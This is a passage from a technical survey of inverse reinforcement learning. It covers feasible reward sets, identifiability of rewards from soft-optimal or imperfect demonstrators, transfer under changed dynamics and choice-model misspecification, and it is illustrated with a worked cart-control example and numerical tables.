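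Normalising the integral of the excess doesn't remove the ambiguity from shaping, because adding v(x) − γ·E[v(x′)] to the cost and v to u leaves the excess unchanged. In the cart example, every cost in the half-plane has excess 2.618α(a + 0.618x)². Normalising its integral over a bounded region fixes α but leaves c free, which reduces the half-plane to a line.

The constraint also stops excluding constants once the tolerance ε is large enough. For the zero cost, setting u to a negative constant −b makes the excess (1 − γ)b everywhere. This integrates to one if b is 1/((1 − γ)V), where V is the volume of the whole state–action space. The demonstrator's total excess is b, so the set includes the zero cost for any ε of at least b. With γ = 0.99 and a state and an action that each range from −10 to 10, that threshold is 0.25.

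### From infinitely many constraints to a finite programme

The test still has infinitely many unknowns, because c and u can be any smooth functions. Kamoutsi and colleagues restrict c to weighted sums of n_c chosen functions and u to weighted sums of n_u others, and cap the total size of the weights. Solving a linear programme then gives the weights that satisfy the two inequalities and the normalisation with the smallest possible ε.

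This smallest ε measures how well the chosen functions can explain the behaviour. It is zero if the demonstrator is optimal and weighted sums of the chosen functions can represent the true cost and its value function exactly. Otherwise it is at most a constant times the error of the best approximations to that cost and value function. Kamoutsi and colleagues treat a large ε as a sign that the programme needs more functions. But ε would also be large if the demonstrator weren't optimal under any available cost, so it has the same ambiguity as the slack in a margin method.

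There is also one constraint for every state and action. The programme draws N state–action pairs at random and imposes the constraint only on those. The guarantee for the resulting cost has two steps:

1. A general theorem about sampled constraints shows that if N is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the solution violates the constraint on at most a fraction η of all state–action pairs.
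2. Because the excess varies smoothly, a deep violation at one point would spread to a ball of points around it. If the violating fraction is smaller than such a ball, no violation can be deep.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned cost therefore satisfies both inequalities at all states and actions, with a tolerance only slightly larger than the programme's ε.

The second step is expensive in high dimensions, because the volume of a ball of radius ρ in d dimensions shrinks like ρᵈ. For n variables, a sufficient number of samples is

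N = (2/η)·log(1/δ) + 2n + (2n/η)·log(2/η).

Suppose the programme has 13 variables and the analyst wants 95% confidence. As a simplification, let η be 0.1ᵈ, the share of the space filled by a cube whose sides are a tenth of the full range.

| Dimensions of state and action together | Sampled constraints |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 14,400 |
| 4 | about 2.6 million |
| 6 | about 380 million |
| 10 | about 6 × 10¹² |

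The true requirement is usually worse, because the exact η also shrinks as the cost functions get steeper, and because 13 variables are too few in ten dimensions, where a general quadratic cost alone has 66 coefficients. Kamoutsi and colleagues describe the approach as suited to small and medium-sized problems. They suggest sampling from the states and actions that the demonstrator visits, which might scale better. But a demonstrator who never randomises takes only one action in each state, so the samples would also need to include alternative actions.

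If the demonstrator's policy and the dynamics are unknown, the programme replaces the averages with estimates from demonstrations and from a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The theorem for this case is very pessimistic. It requires more than a trillion demonstrated trajectories for a two-dimensional problem with nine cost functions that never exceed 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

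### A one-dimensional experiment

Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the programme on a problem similar to the cart. The state moves from x to −1.5x + a, plus random noise. The true cost is x² + a², the discount factor is 0.99, and both x and a stay between −10 and 10. The learner could build the cost from nine functions: 1, x, a, xa, x², a², x²a, xa² and x²a². It built the value function from 1, x and x². The nine cost weights, the three value-function weights and ε are the 13 variables in the table above.

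They repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each sample size. Sampling more constraints made the learned cost more likely to pass the full test, but it also raised the smallest achievable ε because the programme had more constraints to satisfy. The programme needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. As the sample grew, the demonstrator's total cost under the average of the learned costs approached the lowest possible total. When the dynamics were unknown, the programme needed many more state–action samples to reach the same confidence.

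The experiment confirms that sampling constraints works in one dimension when the true cost is among the candidates. It did not measure how close the learned weights were to those of x² + a². Passing the test doesn't show that they were close, since shaped versions of the true cost pass it too.

### Scoring one reward at a time

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) showed in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that estimating the exact set of compatible rewards is impractical in large state spaces, even when the problem has a lot of structure. They studied linear Markov decision processes, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are both weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. In these processes, the number of samples of the demonstrator's behaviour must still grow at least in proportion to the number of states. A compatible reward has to make the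 demonstrator's action best in every state the demonstrator visits, so the learner has to see what the demonstrator does in each one. If the demonstrator's policy is already known, the amount of exploration needed depends on d instead of the number of states.

Restricting rewards to a few features can also leave no useful reward in the exact set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if no weighting of the features separates the demonstrator's actions from the alternatives at any time step, the set contains only the zero reward.

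Their solution is to give each reward a compatibility score equal to the demonstrator's regret under that reward. In their example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a vegetable soup. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. One candidate reward swaps the values of the muffin and the cake, and another gives the soup 1 and the other two −1. The exact set excludes both candidates, but their scores, 0.01 and 2 respectively, show that the first is nearly right.

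The score is only as informative as the demonstrations. A candidate that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1 also scores 0.01, although it is badly wrong about the soup. The person only chose the muffin, so the demonstrations don't show how the other two compare. Like any regret, the score also depends on the units of the reward, so a threshold is meaningful only for rewards on a common scale.

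Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using any reward. Given a candidate reward, it uses the exploration data to estimate the best possible return and the demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's return. It accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold. For episodes of H steps, the number of demonstrations required grows like H³d/ε² and the number of exploratory episodes like H⁵d²/ε². Neither depends on the number of states, because the demonstrator's return depends only on the average features and not on the action in each state. If the threshold is set to ε, then with high probability the algorithm accepts every feasible reward and no reward with a score above 2ε.

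"Linear" is a stronger condition here than in control theory. The cart's dynamics, x′ = x + a, are linear in the ordinary sense, but no finite list of features can express its transition probabilities as weighted sums, because every next position would need its own feature. Lazzati and colleagues say the linearity assumption is too strong for many real applications. They also ran no experiments. CATY-IRL evaluates only one reward at a time, so someone still has to propose the candidates.

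### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Poiani and colleagues consider one optimal demonstrator and several worse ones, such as a professional racing driver and some trainees. The learner knows a bound ξ on how far each trainee falls short of the professional. In their simplest example, the professional takes action 1 in some state and a trainee takes action 2. The professional's choice implies that action 1 has at least as high a reward as action 2. The trainee's choice, together with the bound, implies that the difference is at most ξ.

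In general, each trainee's data limits the penalty for actions that only that trainee takes. If neither the professional nor the trainee randomises and γ = 0.99, this penalty can be as large as 100 without the trainee's data, but no larger than ξ with it. A trainee is therefore most informative when they behave very differently from the professional but do almost as well. If the trainees randomise, the learner needs extra data to see their rarer actions.

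*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require an optimal demonstrator. Each demonstrator k has a tolerance εₖ, and the learner keeps only rewards under which every demonstrator's regret is within their own tolerance. The constraints are again linear. The method applies the tolerance only to the demonstrator's total and enforces the inequality for individual states and actions exactly, so εₖ bounds the regret directly, with no factor of 101.

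In the cart example, two imperfect operators can be more informative than one who seems perfect. Suppose the true ratio is 1, one operator uses a gain of 0.56, and another uses 0.68. Each is about 0.7% worse than optimal.

| Tolerance for each operator | Ratios that fit 0.56 | Ratios that fit 0.68 | Ratios that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.55 to 0.95 | 1.05 to 2.07 | none |
| 1% | 0.49 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 2.45 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
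| 2% | 0.42 to 1.31 | 0.79 to 3.20 | 0.79 to 1.31 |

With a 1% tolerance, the two operators together narrow the ratio to between 0.93 and 1.08, whereas a single operator at the exact optimum left it between 0.67 and 1.58. The two operators err in opposite directions, so each rules out ratios that the other allows.

Kim and colleagues prove two versions of this result. In the first, the set is accurate if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the tolerances are small. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but every badly wrong reward must conflict with at least one demonstrator whose true regret is close to the stated tolerance. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. It always shrinks the set if the new demonstrator's tolerance is less than the share of time they spend on state–action pairs the others have not visited, divided by the number of pairs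 the others have visited. For rewards that add up to one, a new demonstrator who spends 20% of the time on new pairs, when the others have visited 100, needs a tolerance below 0.002.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one test, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. In another, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second knew about two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew about all of them. The table gives the regret of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

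| What the demonstrators knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy IRL fits the pooled behaviour of all demonstrators. When each demonstrator knows only one portal, 19 out of 20 ignore any given portal, so more data hardly improve the fit. The tolerance constraints make it possible to learn from what each demonstrator gets right, even when that demonstrator is wrong about most of the map.

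A reward that is the same everywhere would score perfectly on this measure, because it gives every policy zero regret. Kim and colleagues choose from the set in a way that avoids such rewards. They also fixed the maximum entropy method's consistency parameter β at 1 for every demonstrator, and a method that estimated β separately for each one might have done better.

They ran a second test with a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls in place of the rest. They measured how often the learned score ranked the correct answer above one with at most one wrong call. This win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would get. The researchers did not train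 a model on the learned score, so the test shows only that the score ranks these answers better.

All of this depends on knowing the tolerances. On the cart, a tolerance of 0.5% is too strict for either operator and leaves no compatible ratios, so the analyst can at least see that something is wrong. With a single operator, the analyst would not see the error. For example, an operator with a gain of 0.70 is 1.2% worse than optimal when the true ratio is 1. A tolerance of 1% gives a range of 1.04 to 2.86, which excludes the true ratio. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tolerances are often unknown. They suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data, and they leave a more principled method to future work.

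### Choosing one reward from the set

A planner usually needs a single reward from the set. As with the cart in the first section, the choice matters little if the planner will control the same system as the demonstrator. In a different environment, rewards from the set can lead to very different behaviour. Observing the same demonstrator under several dynamics can shrink the set before this choice, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers how to choose those dynamics.

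Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the gap in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be much worse, such as random actions or a language model before fine-tuning. This excludes any reward that gives the demonstrator and the baseline the same return, if the set contains something better. But a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner of the set, so the method tends to pick an extreme reward, and the baseline determines which one. Suppose the two cart operators have narrowed the ratio of the weights q and r to between 0.93 and 1.08, and the weights add up to one. A sluggish baseline with a gain of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.08, because the operators beat it on distance. A baseline that overshoots with a gain of 1.5 gives 0.93, because they beat it mainly on effort.

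Kim and colleagues also describe two ways to shrink the set before choosing a reward. One penalises rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal. The other uses information, when available, about how much better one demonstrator is than another.

Another approach is to plan with the centroid, the average of all the rewards in the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares this with two alternatives. Choosing an arbitrary reward from the set works well only if it is close to the true reward. Minimising the worst-case regret over the set can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Minimising the average regret requires only the centroid, just as a Bayesian learner needs only the posterior mean.

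The average depends on how the rewards are weighted. Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior weights all rewards between −1 and 1 equally. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior favours some policies, because they are optimal for a larger volume of rewards. They replace the limits on the reward with limits on the value function and on the advantage, which is the gain or loss from taking one action before returning to the policy. Every deterministic policy is then optimal for the same volume of rewards.

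With this correction, the centroid has a simple formula for each model of the demonstrator:

- If the demonstrator is optimal and never randomises, the reward in each visited state is 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for every other action.
- If the demonstrator's policy is soft-optimal, the reward is log π(a | s), the trivial fit that Rawat and Rust described.
- Under Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, it is the logarithm of π(a | s) divided by the probability of the most likely action in that state.

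These formulas require no planning or knowledge of the dynamics. If an optimal demonstrator visits 100 states, each in at least 5% of runs, about 150 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

The formulas also show that the set reveals little about the demonstrator's goals. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid and then reversed the arrow actions, so that pressing "right" moved the agent left. A learner that planned with the centroid tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the same states. But a demonstrator who had pressed "right" to reach something on the right would presumably have wanted the learner to press "left".

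Lazzati and Metelli derived the centroids for finite sets of states and actions. Their formula for an optimal demonstrator would work badly on the cart. At x = 1, it would give the action −0.618 a reward of 1, and give both −0.617 and a push in the wrong direction a reward of 0. Averaging over all feasible penalties removes the information that nearby actions are nearly as good. To keep that information, an analyst has to restrict the set to smooth costs, as Kamoutsi and colleagues do with their chosen functions.

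## What behaviour can and cannot identify about the reward

Identifiability theorems describe the uncertainty about a reward that would remain even if the observer knew the demonstrator's policy exactly. In most of these theorems, the policy determines the reward up to a particular kind of transformation, so the observer can rule out any other change to the reward. The kind of transformation depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions.

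### What an exactly known policy leaves open

For finite problems, Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward are undetectable under the main models of the demonstrator. An exactly optimal demonstrator reveals which actions are best, but not how much worse the others are. At x = 1 the cart's operator takes the action −0.618, so the observer learns that −0.5 is worse, but not whether it is worse by a millionth or by a million.

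The behaviour of a soft-optimal demonstrator, who maximises return plus an entropy bonus, narrows down the reward much further. If the observer knows the consistency parameter β and the reward depends only on the state and action, shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves this behaviour the same. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood leaves exactly the same ambiguity.

| Demonstrator | Undetectable changes to the reward | Quadratic costs that fit the cart |
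|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | Shaping, and any positive penalties for actions that are not optimal | α(x² + a²) + c(a² + 2xa), any α > 0 and any c |
| Soft-optimal, β known | Shaping | x² + a² + c(a² + 2xa), any c |
| Soft-optimal, β unknown | Shaping and positive rescaling | α(x² + a²) + c(a² + 2xa), any α > 0 and any c |

The top and bottom rows allow the same quadratic costs because a quadratic penalty can vary only in size. If the cost need not be quadratic, the rows differ because the soft-optimal operator's behaviour still reveals the shape of the penalty, while the exactly optimal operator's does not.

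Rewards that depend on the next state are ambiguous in another way. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome produces the same behaviour as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, because only the average affects the choice.

An observer who sees trajectories instead of the policy also learns nothing about the rewards of transitions that cannot occur. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the trajectories barely constrain the rewards in unvisited states, which only have to be low enough that leaving the demonstrated route does not increase the return.

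### A formula for every reward that fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave a formula for all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy. Write λ for the weight on the entropy bonus, which equals 1/β. The soft-optimal policy satisfies

λ·log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)].

Substituting for Q and rearranging gives

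R(s, a) = λ·log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)].

The observer knows the first term from the policy but doesn't know V. Cao and colleagues proved that V can be any function of the state. For each function v, exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal with v as its value. The proof compares v with the soft value of the reward built from v. The recursion for the soft value makes the largest gap between the two at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, the gap must be zero.

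With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 50 numbers, but the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves 10 unknowns, one for each state. Cao and colleagues ran a numerical test of this size in which the observer knew the policy and the dynamics exactly. Their fit reproduced the policy almost perfectly but returned the wrong reward.

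For the soft-optimal cart, the formula can be written out in full. Measured as a cost, the first term is

2.618(a + 0.618x)² = x² + a² + 1.618(a² + 2xa),

up to a constant. An observer who sets V to zero therefore recovers the true cost plus 1.618 units of the shaping term. This is the trivial fit from the earlier sections, and Cao and colleagues point out that it treats the demonstrator as short-sighted. It counts the future benefit of being near the target as part of the immediate reward for moving there.

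### Why a noisy demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one

With β = 100, the operator at x = 1 chooses actions near −0.5 about 38 times less often than actions near −0.618. Taking the logarithm of 38 and dividing by β gives 0.036, which is the extra cost of the action −0.5. An observer can therefore infer how bad each mistake is from how often the operator makes it. If the operator never made mistakes, the observer could learn only which action is best.

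Skalse and colleagues found the same effect in comparisons. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. If they never make an error, their answers reveal only this order, not whether they would prefer B to a coin toss between A and C. If their errors follow the Boltzmann model, how often they pick the worse option in each pair also reveals the size of the gap between the two, so their preference between B and the coin toss can be predicted.

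This extra information depends on the precise form of the noise and on having enough data to measure frequencies. In a finite problem, the observer can count how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and these frequencies converge to the true probabilities. In a continuous space, the demonstrator almost never visits the same position twice or repeats an action exactly, so the observer cannot estimate the probabilities by counting.

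The observer has to assume that similar actions in similar states have similar probabilities. This works well close to the demonstrator's usual behaviour. If the penalty is quadratic, a thousand observed actions determine its size to within about 4 or 5%. Further away, there is soon little evidence. An action that misses −0.618 by 0.2 adds only 6% to the cost of the whole run, but the soft-optimal operator makes an error at least that large only about once in 200,000 actions. The observer therefore has to extrapolate the cost of such an action from much smaller errors.

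### Identifiability in general spaces

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended the identifiability theorem to almost any state and action space, including continuous ones. The paper considers tasks with a fixed number of steps, bounded rewards and a base measure with finite total volume, such as ordinary length on a bounded range of actions.

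In this setting, two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes in regions the demonstrator has no chance of visiting. These regions don't depend on the reward, because a soft-optimal policy gives some probability to every region of actions with positive volume. The observer can therefore predict where demonstrations will be uninformative.

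In a continuous space, a single point has no volume, so behaviour cannot reveal the reward at any one point. Suppose the reward includes an enormous bonus for taking exactly the action −0.5 at x = 1. A soft-optimal demonstrator has zero probability of taking exactly that action, so it behaves as it would without the bonus, while a planner that maximises the reward exactly would choose it. Requiring the reward to vary smoothly excludes such spikes. This difficulty does not arise in finite problems, because a soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action with positive probability.

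When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the theorem becomes a test on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the best achievable soft return with respect to the weights. H measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices vary the long-run total of each feature. Changing the weights in some direction is undetectable exactly when H is zero in that direction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that these directions are the same for every choice of weights. If xa is among the cart's features, the shaping term a² + 2xa is one such direction.

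### Two ways to fit a reward, and where they part

Most entropy-based methods fit the reward either by maximum likelihood or by a min-max formulation. The min-max formulation, on which both maximum causal entropy IRL and GAIL rest, looks for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best policy, counting the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour connect the two with an identity that holds for every trajectory:

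(best soft return) − (reward collected) + (luck) = −λ·Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The left side without the luck term is the min-max loss, and the right side is the likelihood loss multiplied by λ. The luck term adds up how much better the state reached at each step was than the average state that could have followed. With unlimited data, it averages to zero, so both methods find the same reward. If the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, the luck term is always zero, so the methods also agree on any finite set of demonstrations.

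With random outcomes and finite data, the likelihood and min-max losses can differ, and the likelihood loss may lose the convexity it has in deterministic problems. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps, two states and one demonstrated trajectory. The likelihood loss is 1.29 for one reward, 1.48 for another and 1.64 for the reward halfway between them. Because the loss rises between the two rewards, a search that only moves downhill could get stuck on the worse side. The min-max loss is always convex, so it avoids this problem, but it treats luck in the demonstrations as information about the reward. Whether any method can avoid both problems is an open question.

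Behaviour cloning is equivalent to min-max IRL with rewards restricted to the form λ·log π(a | s). This holds for finite data, even when outcomes are random.

### How fast the error shrinks

Earlier guarantees for the min-max method had a loss that fell like 1/√n with the number of demonstrations n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a rate of 1/n. Write e for the difference between the estimated and best-fitting weights. For d features, deterministic dynamics and a demonstrator who really is soft-optimal, they show that with high probability

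eᵀHe is at most of the order of λd/n,

once n is large enough. Up to logarithmic factors, no other method can improve on this. With random dynamics, the bound on the min-max method is larger because of luck.

The demonstrations affect the min-max loss only through their average feature totals, and the error in an average shrinks like 1/√n. Near its minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic with curvature H, so an error in the averages shifts the minimum by a proportional amount. Squaring this shift gives the 1/n rate. Most of the proof shows that the curvature changes slowly enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. Unlike earlier guarantees for recovering the weights, the result doesn't require the demonstrator to visit every part of the space.

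Multiplying by H makes the rate look better than it may be for someone who wants to know the weights. Suppose each demonstration contains two separate choices, each between a standard option and an alternative. The parameter θ₁ is how much better the standard option is in one choice, and θ₂ is the same for the other. Let λ = 1, θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 6. The demonstrator then takes the standard option half the time in one choice and 99.75% of the time in the other. For a choice with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). With 10,000 demonstrations, the typical errors are:

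| Parameter | Curvature | Typical error | Squared error × curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| θ₂ = 6 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |

The weighted errors are equal and add up to 2/n, as the theorem predicts, but the estimate of θ₂ is ten times less precise. Reducing its error to 0.02 would take a million demonstrations. With only 100, there is a 78% chance that the demonstrator never takes the poor alternative, in which case the estimate of θ₂ rises to whatever limit the analyst has set. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a large enough n, and the required n grows as the smallest curvature shrinks.

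The weighting is appropriate for predicting the same demonstrator in the same situation, where an error of 0.2 in θ₂ changes the predicted probability by only about 0.05 percentage points. But if a new environment adds a bonus of 6 to the poor alternative, making the two options equally good, the same error changes the predicted probability by 5 percentage points.

The 1/n rate also applies when no available reward fits the demonstrator, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward instead of the true one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran no experiments and leave rewards that are not linear in the features to future work. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives finite-data guarantees. It uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit and bounds the error in estimating that reward, which may not be the demonstrator's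 own.

### When two rewards disagree after the dynamics change

Shaping does not change the optimal policy as long as the dynamics stay the same. On the original cart, the optimal action is −0.618x under both the true cost x² + a² and its shaped version from the first section, x² − 2xa. Loading the cart so that an action moves it only a fraction b as far changes the dynamics to x′ = x + b·a.

Since x′² − x² = 2b·xa + b²·a², and the cart goes from 1 to 0, adding up over a run gives

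total of (x² − 2xa) = 1/b + total of (x² + b·a²).

On the loaded cart, the shaped cost therefore acts like a cost with effort weight b. When b = 1, this is the true cost plus a constant. For smaller b, a learner that plans with the shaped cost gives too little weight to effort.

| Response b | Best action under x² + a² | Best action under x² − 2xa | Extra true cost of using the shaped version |
|---|---|---|---|
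| 1 | −0.62x | −0.62x | none |
| 0.5 | −0.78x | −1.00x | 4% |
| 0.1 | −0.95x | −2.70x | 69% |

If the controls are reversed (b = −1), the shaped cost rewards effort and has no best action, because pushing harder always lowers it. If the motor's limit is 1.5x, the learner pushes at that limit, overshoots the target on every step and incurs 2.7 times the minimum true cost. Demonstrations on the original cart could not have revealed this problem.

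Rewards that depend on the next state can fail even more badly. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the outcome probabilities for a state and action change, a reward that fits the original environment perfectly can have any average value for that state and action in the new one. For example, the action −0.618 never moves the original cart from 1 to 0.69, but it does when b = 0.5, and the demonstrations place no limit on the reward for that transition.

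### Watching the same reward in two environments

If the reward stays the same while the dynamics or the discount factor change, the observer can write down the formula of Cao and colleagues once for each environment. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the reward:

[V₁(s) − γ₁·E₁V₁(s′)] − [V₂(s) − γ₂·E₂V₂(s′)] = λ·log π₂(a | s) − λ·log π₁(a | s).

The right side is known, and the left side is linear in the two unknown value functions. Each state and action gives one equation. With enough variety among the actions, these equations determine both functions up to a constant, and the formula then gives the reward up to a constant. In the test with 10 states, Cao and colleagues added a second demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.25 to the original one with 0.95. The fit recovered the true reward, apart from a constant and some numerical error.

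*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that is easy to check. For S states, the coefficients form a matrix with 2S columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, its number of independent columns, is 2S − 1. The condition held in a gridworld with 100 squares when one demonstrator had a 40% chance of a random move and the other had a 20% chance, and also when only their discount factors differed.

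Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable, however many demonstrators are observed, if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the demonstrators' actions. The weather is one example. A person may love sunshine, but nothing they do affects how much of it they get, so the preference never shows in their choices.

This ambiguity does not always prevent transfer. A reward learned from demonstrations in two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third exactly when demonstrations in the third would not have narrowed down the reward any further. In a gridworld with wind, Rolland and colleagues found that observing four demonstrators, each in a different wind, was enough to plan for any other wind, although the reward remained ambiguous.

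### How different the environments have to be

A rank condition either holds or fails, which is too coarse a test when the observer has finitely many demonstrations. For the cart, the quadratic costs compatible with the behaviour in each environment form a line, and two lines that are not parallel can cross only at the true cost. If they are nearly parallel, a small error in either line moves the crossing point a long way. The table pairs the original undiscounted cart with several others and shows the angle between the lines in the space of coefficients of x², xa and a².

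| Second environment | Angle between the lines | Movement of the crossing point per unit of error |
|---|---|---|
| Same cart, γ = 0.9 | 2.8° | 20 |
| Response b = 0.5 | 12.5° | 4.6 |
| Same cart, γ = 0.5 | 24° | 2.4 |
| Reversed controls | 53° | 1.25 |

All four pairs identify the cost with perfect data. With real data, a second operator who is only slightly less patient than the first adds almost no information about the cost, while one who works with reversed controls adds a lot.

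*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the rank condition holds but a reward that fits the demonstrations can still transfer badly. The example has two states, and the true reward is 1 in one and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect on the next state in one training environment and a tiny effect in the other, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. The negative of the true reward makes both demonstrators almost optimal, because their actions barely affected which state they reached. In a new environment where actions do matter, a policy trained on this negated reward falls 4.81 short of the optimal total true reward, which cannot exceed 10.

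Principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional subspaces, can replace the rank condition. The first is the smallest angle between the two sets of shaping changes, and each later one is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. Constant changes to the reward belong to both sets, so the first angle is always zero. The rank condition requires only that the other angles are not zero, whereas transfer from finite data depends on how large they are.

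Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that a reward learned from two demonstrators in sufficiently different environments transfers approximately to any dynamics, and that a single demonstrator is enough if the new dynamics are close to the original ones. Their theorems cover finite sets of states and actions, and they test them only in a gridworld.

### What assumptions about the reward can replace

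An observer with only one environment can restrict the reward instead. In the investment model that Rolland and colleagues studied, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, two demonstrators were enough to identify it exactly. The cart example has used a similar restriction since the first section. Its cost has no xa term, which removes the shaping ambiguity.

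Another common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. AIRL, the adversarial method that separates a reward from a shaping term, relies on this assumption for its learned reward to work under new dynamics. Cao and colleagues found that AIRL's conditions, as originally stated, were not precise enough about which actions the demonstrator must have available.

In their corrected version, two states are linked if different actions from the same state can lead to them, and states joined by a chain of links also count as linked. In deterministic problems, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when every state is linked to every other. This condition fails for someone whose shifts alternate between day and night whatever they do. Adding c to the reward for every day state and subtracting c/γ from the reward for every night state leaves their choices unchanged.

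The assumption that the reward depends only on state must also hold for the demonstrator. For the cart, Cao and colleagues' results imply that only a gain of exactly 1 fits a quadratic reward with no effort term. An operator with a gain of 0.618 contradicts the assumption, so the error is at least detectable.

A known deadline can also help identify the reward. Suppose the observer knows when the task ends, that nothing afterwards matters to the operator, and that the reward function is the same at every step. On the last step, the operator considers only the immediate cost. The best last action is to do nothing under x² + a², but −x/2 under the shaped cost x² + a² + (a² + 2xa). The final action therefore distinguishes two costs that produce the same behaviour when the end is far away. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for finite problems, provided that the demonstrator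 can reach every state in the same number of steps and that different sequences of actions divide the time between states in sufficiently varied ways.

### If the demonstrator doesn't choose as assumed

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Identification from a single soft-optimal policy is particularly sensitive to this assumption, because the formula converts any regularity in the errors into reward. Suppose the operator's attention occasionally lapses, so that the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal distribution. The formula then returns a penalty proportional to |a + 0.618x|. The observer would conclude that tiny errors matter to the operator, although the true cost is quadratic and hardly penalises them.

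Under the tolerance model, how often an operator uses each acceptable gain gives no information about the reward, because the operator may favour some gains out of habit. The paradox that a noisy demonstrator can be informative comes from assuming that worse options become rarer at a known rate.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) made the strongest version of this objection in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into actions. Many reward-planner pairs explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, an operator who minimises x² + a² behaves exactly like one who wants to maximise it but always picks the worst available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify the right pair, because some of the absurd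 pairs are about as simple as the sensible one.

Smaller mistakes about the planner also matter, and they are more plausible than the absurd pairs. Skalse and Abate concluded that even mild errors in the choice model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The cart example is less sensitive to such errors. If the true ratio is 1 and the operator's discount factor is 0.9 per step, the best gain is 0.588, and an observer who assumes no discounting infers a ratio of 0.84. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same observer would infer a ratio of 0.29.

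A second environment can test the choice model as well as narrow the reward. Suppose the operator who discounts by 0.9 also drives the loaded cart with b = 0.5. The observer who assumes no discounting now infers a ratio of 0.76, which contradicts the earlier 0.84. Two environments usually give more equations than unknowns, so a wrong model will often leave them without a solution. This check can't expose an operator who always picks the worst policy for a negated reward, because that operator behaves the same in every environment as one who picks the best policy for the original reward. Ruling this out requires assuming that people are at least trying to get what they want.

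The theorems also hold for some variations of the model. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still apply if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy bonus, provided the observer knows which one. They leave open whether this flexibility captures real behaviour better. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 results also cover demonstrators who are not quite optimal, but with an extra error term.

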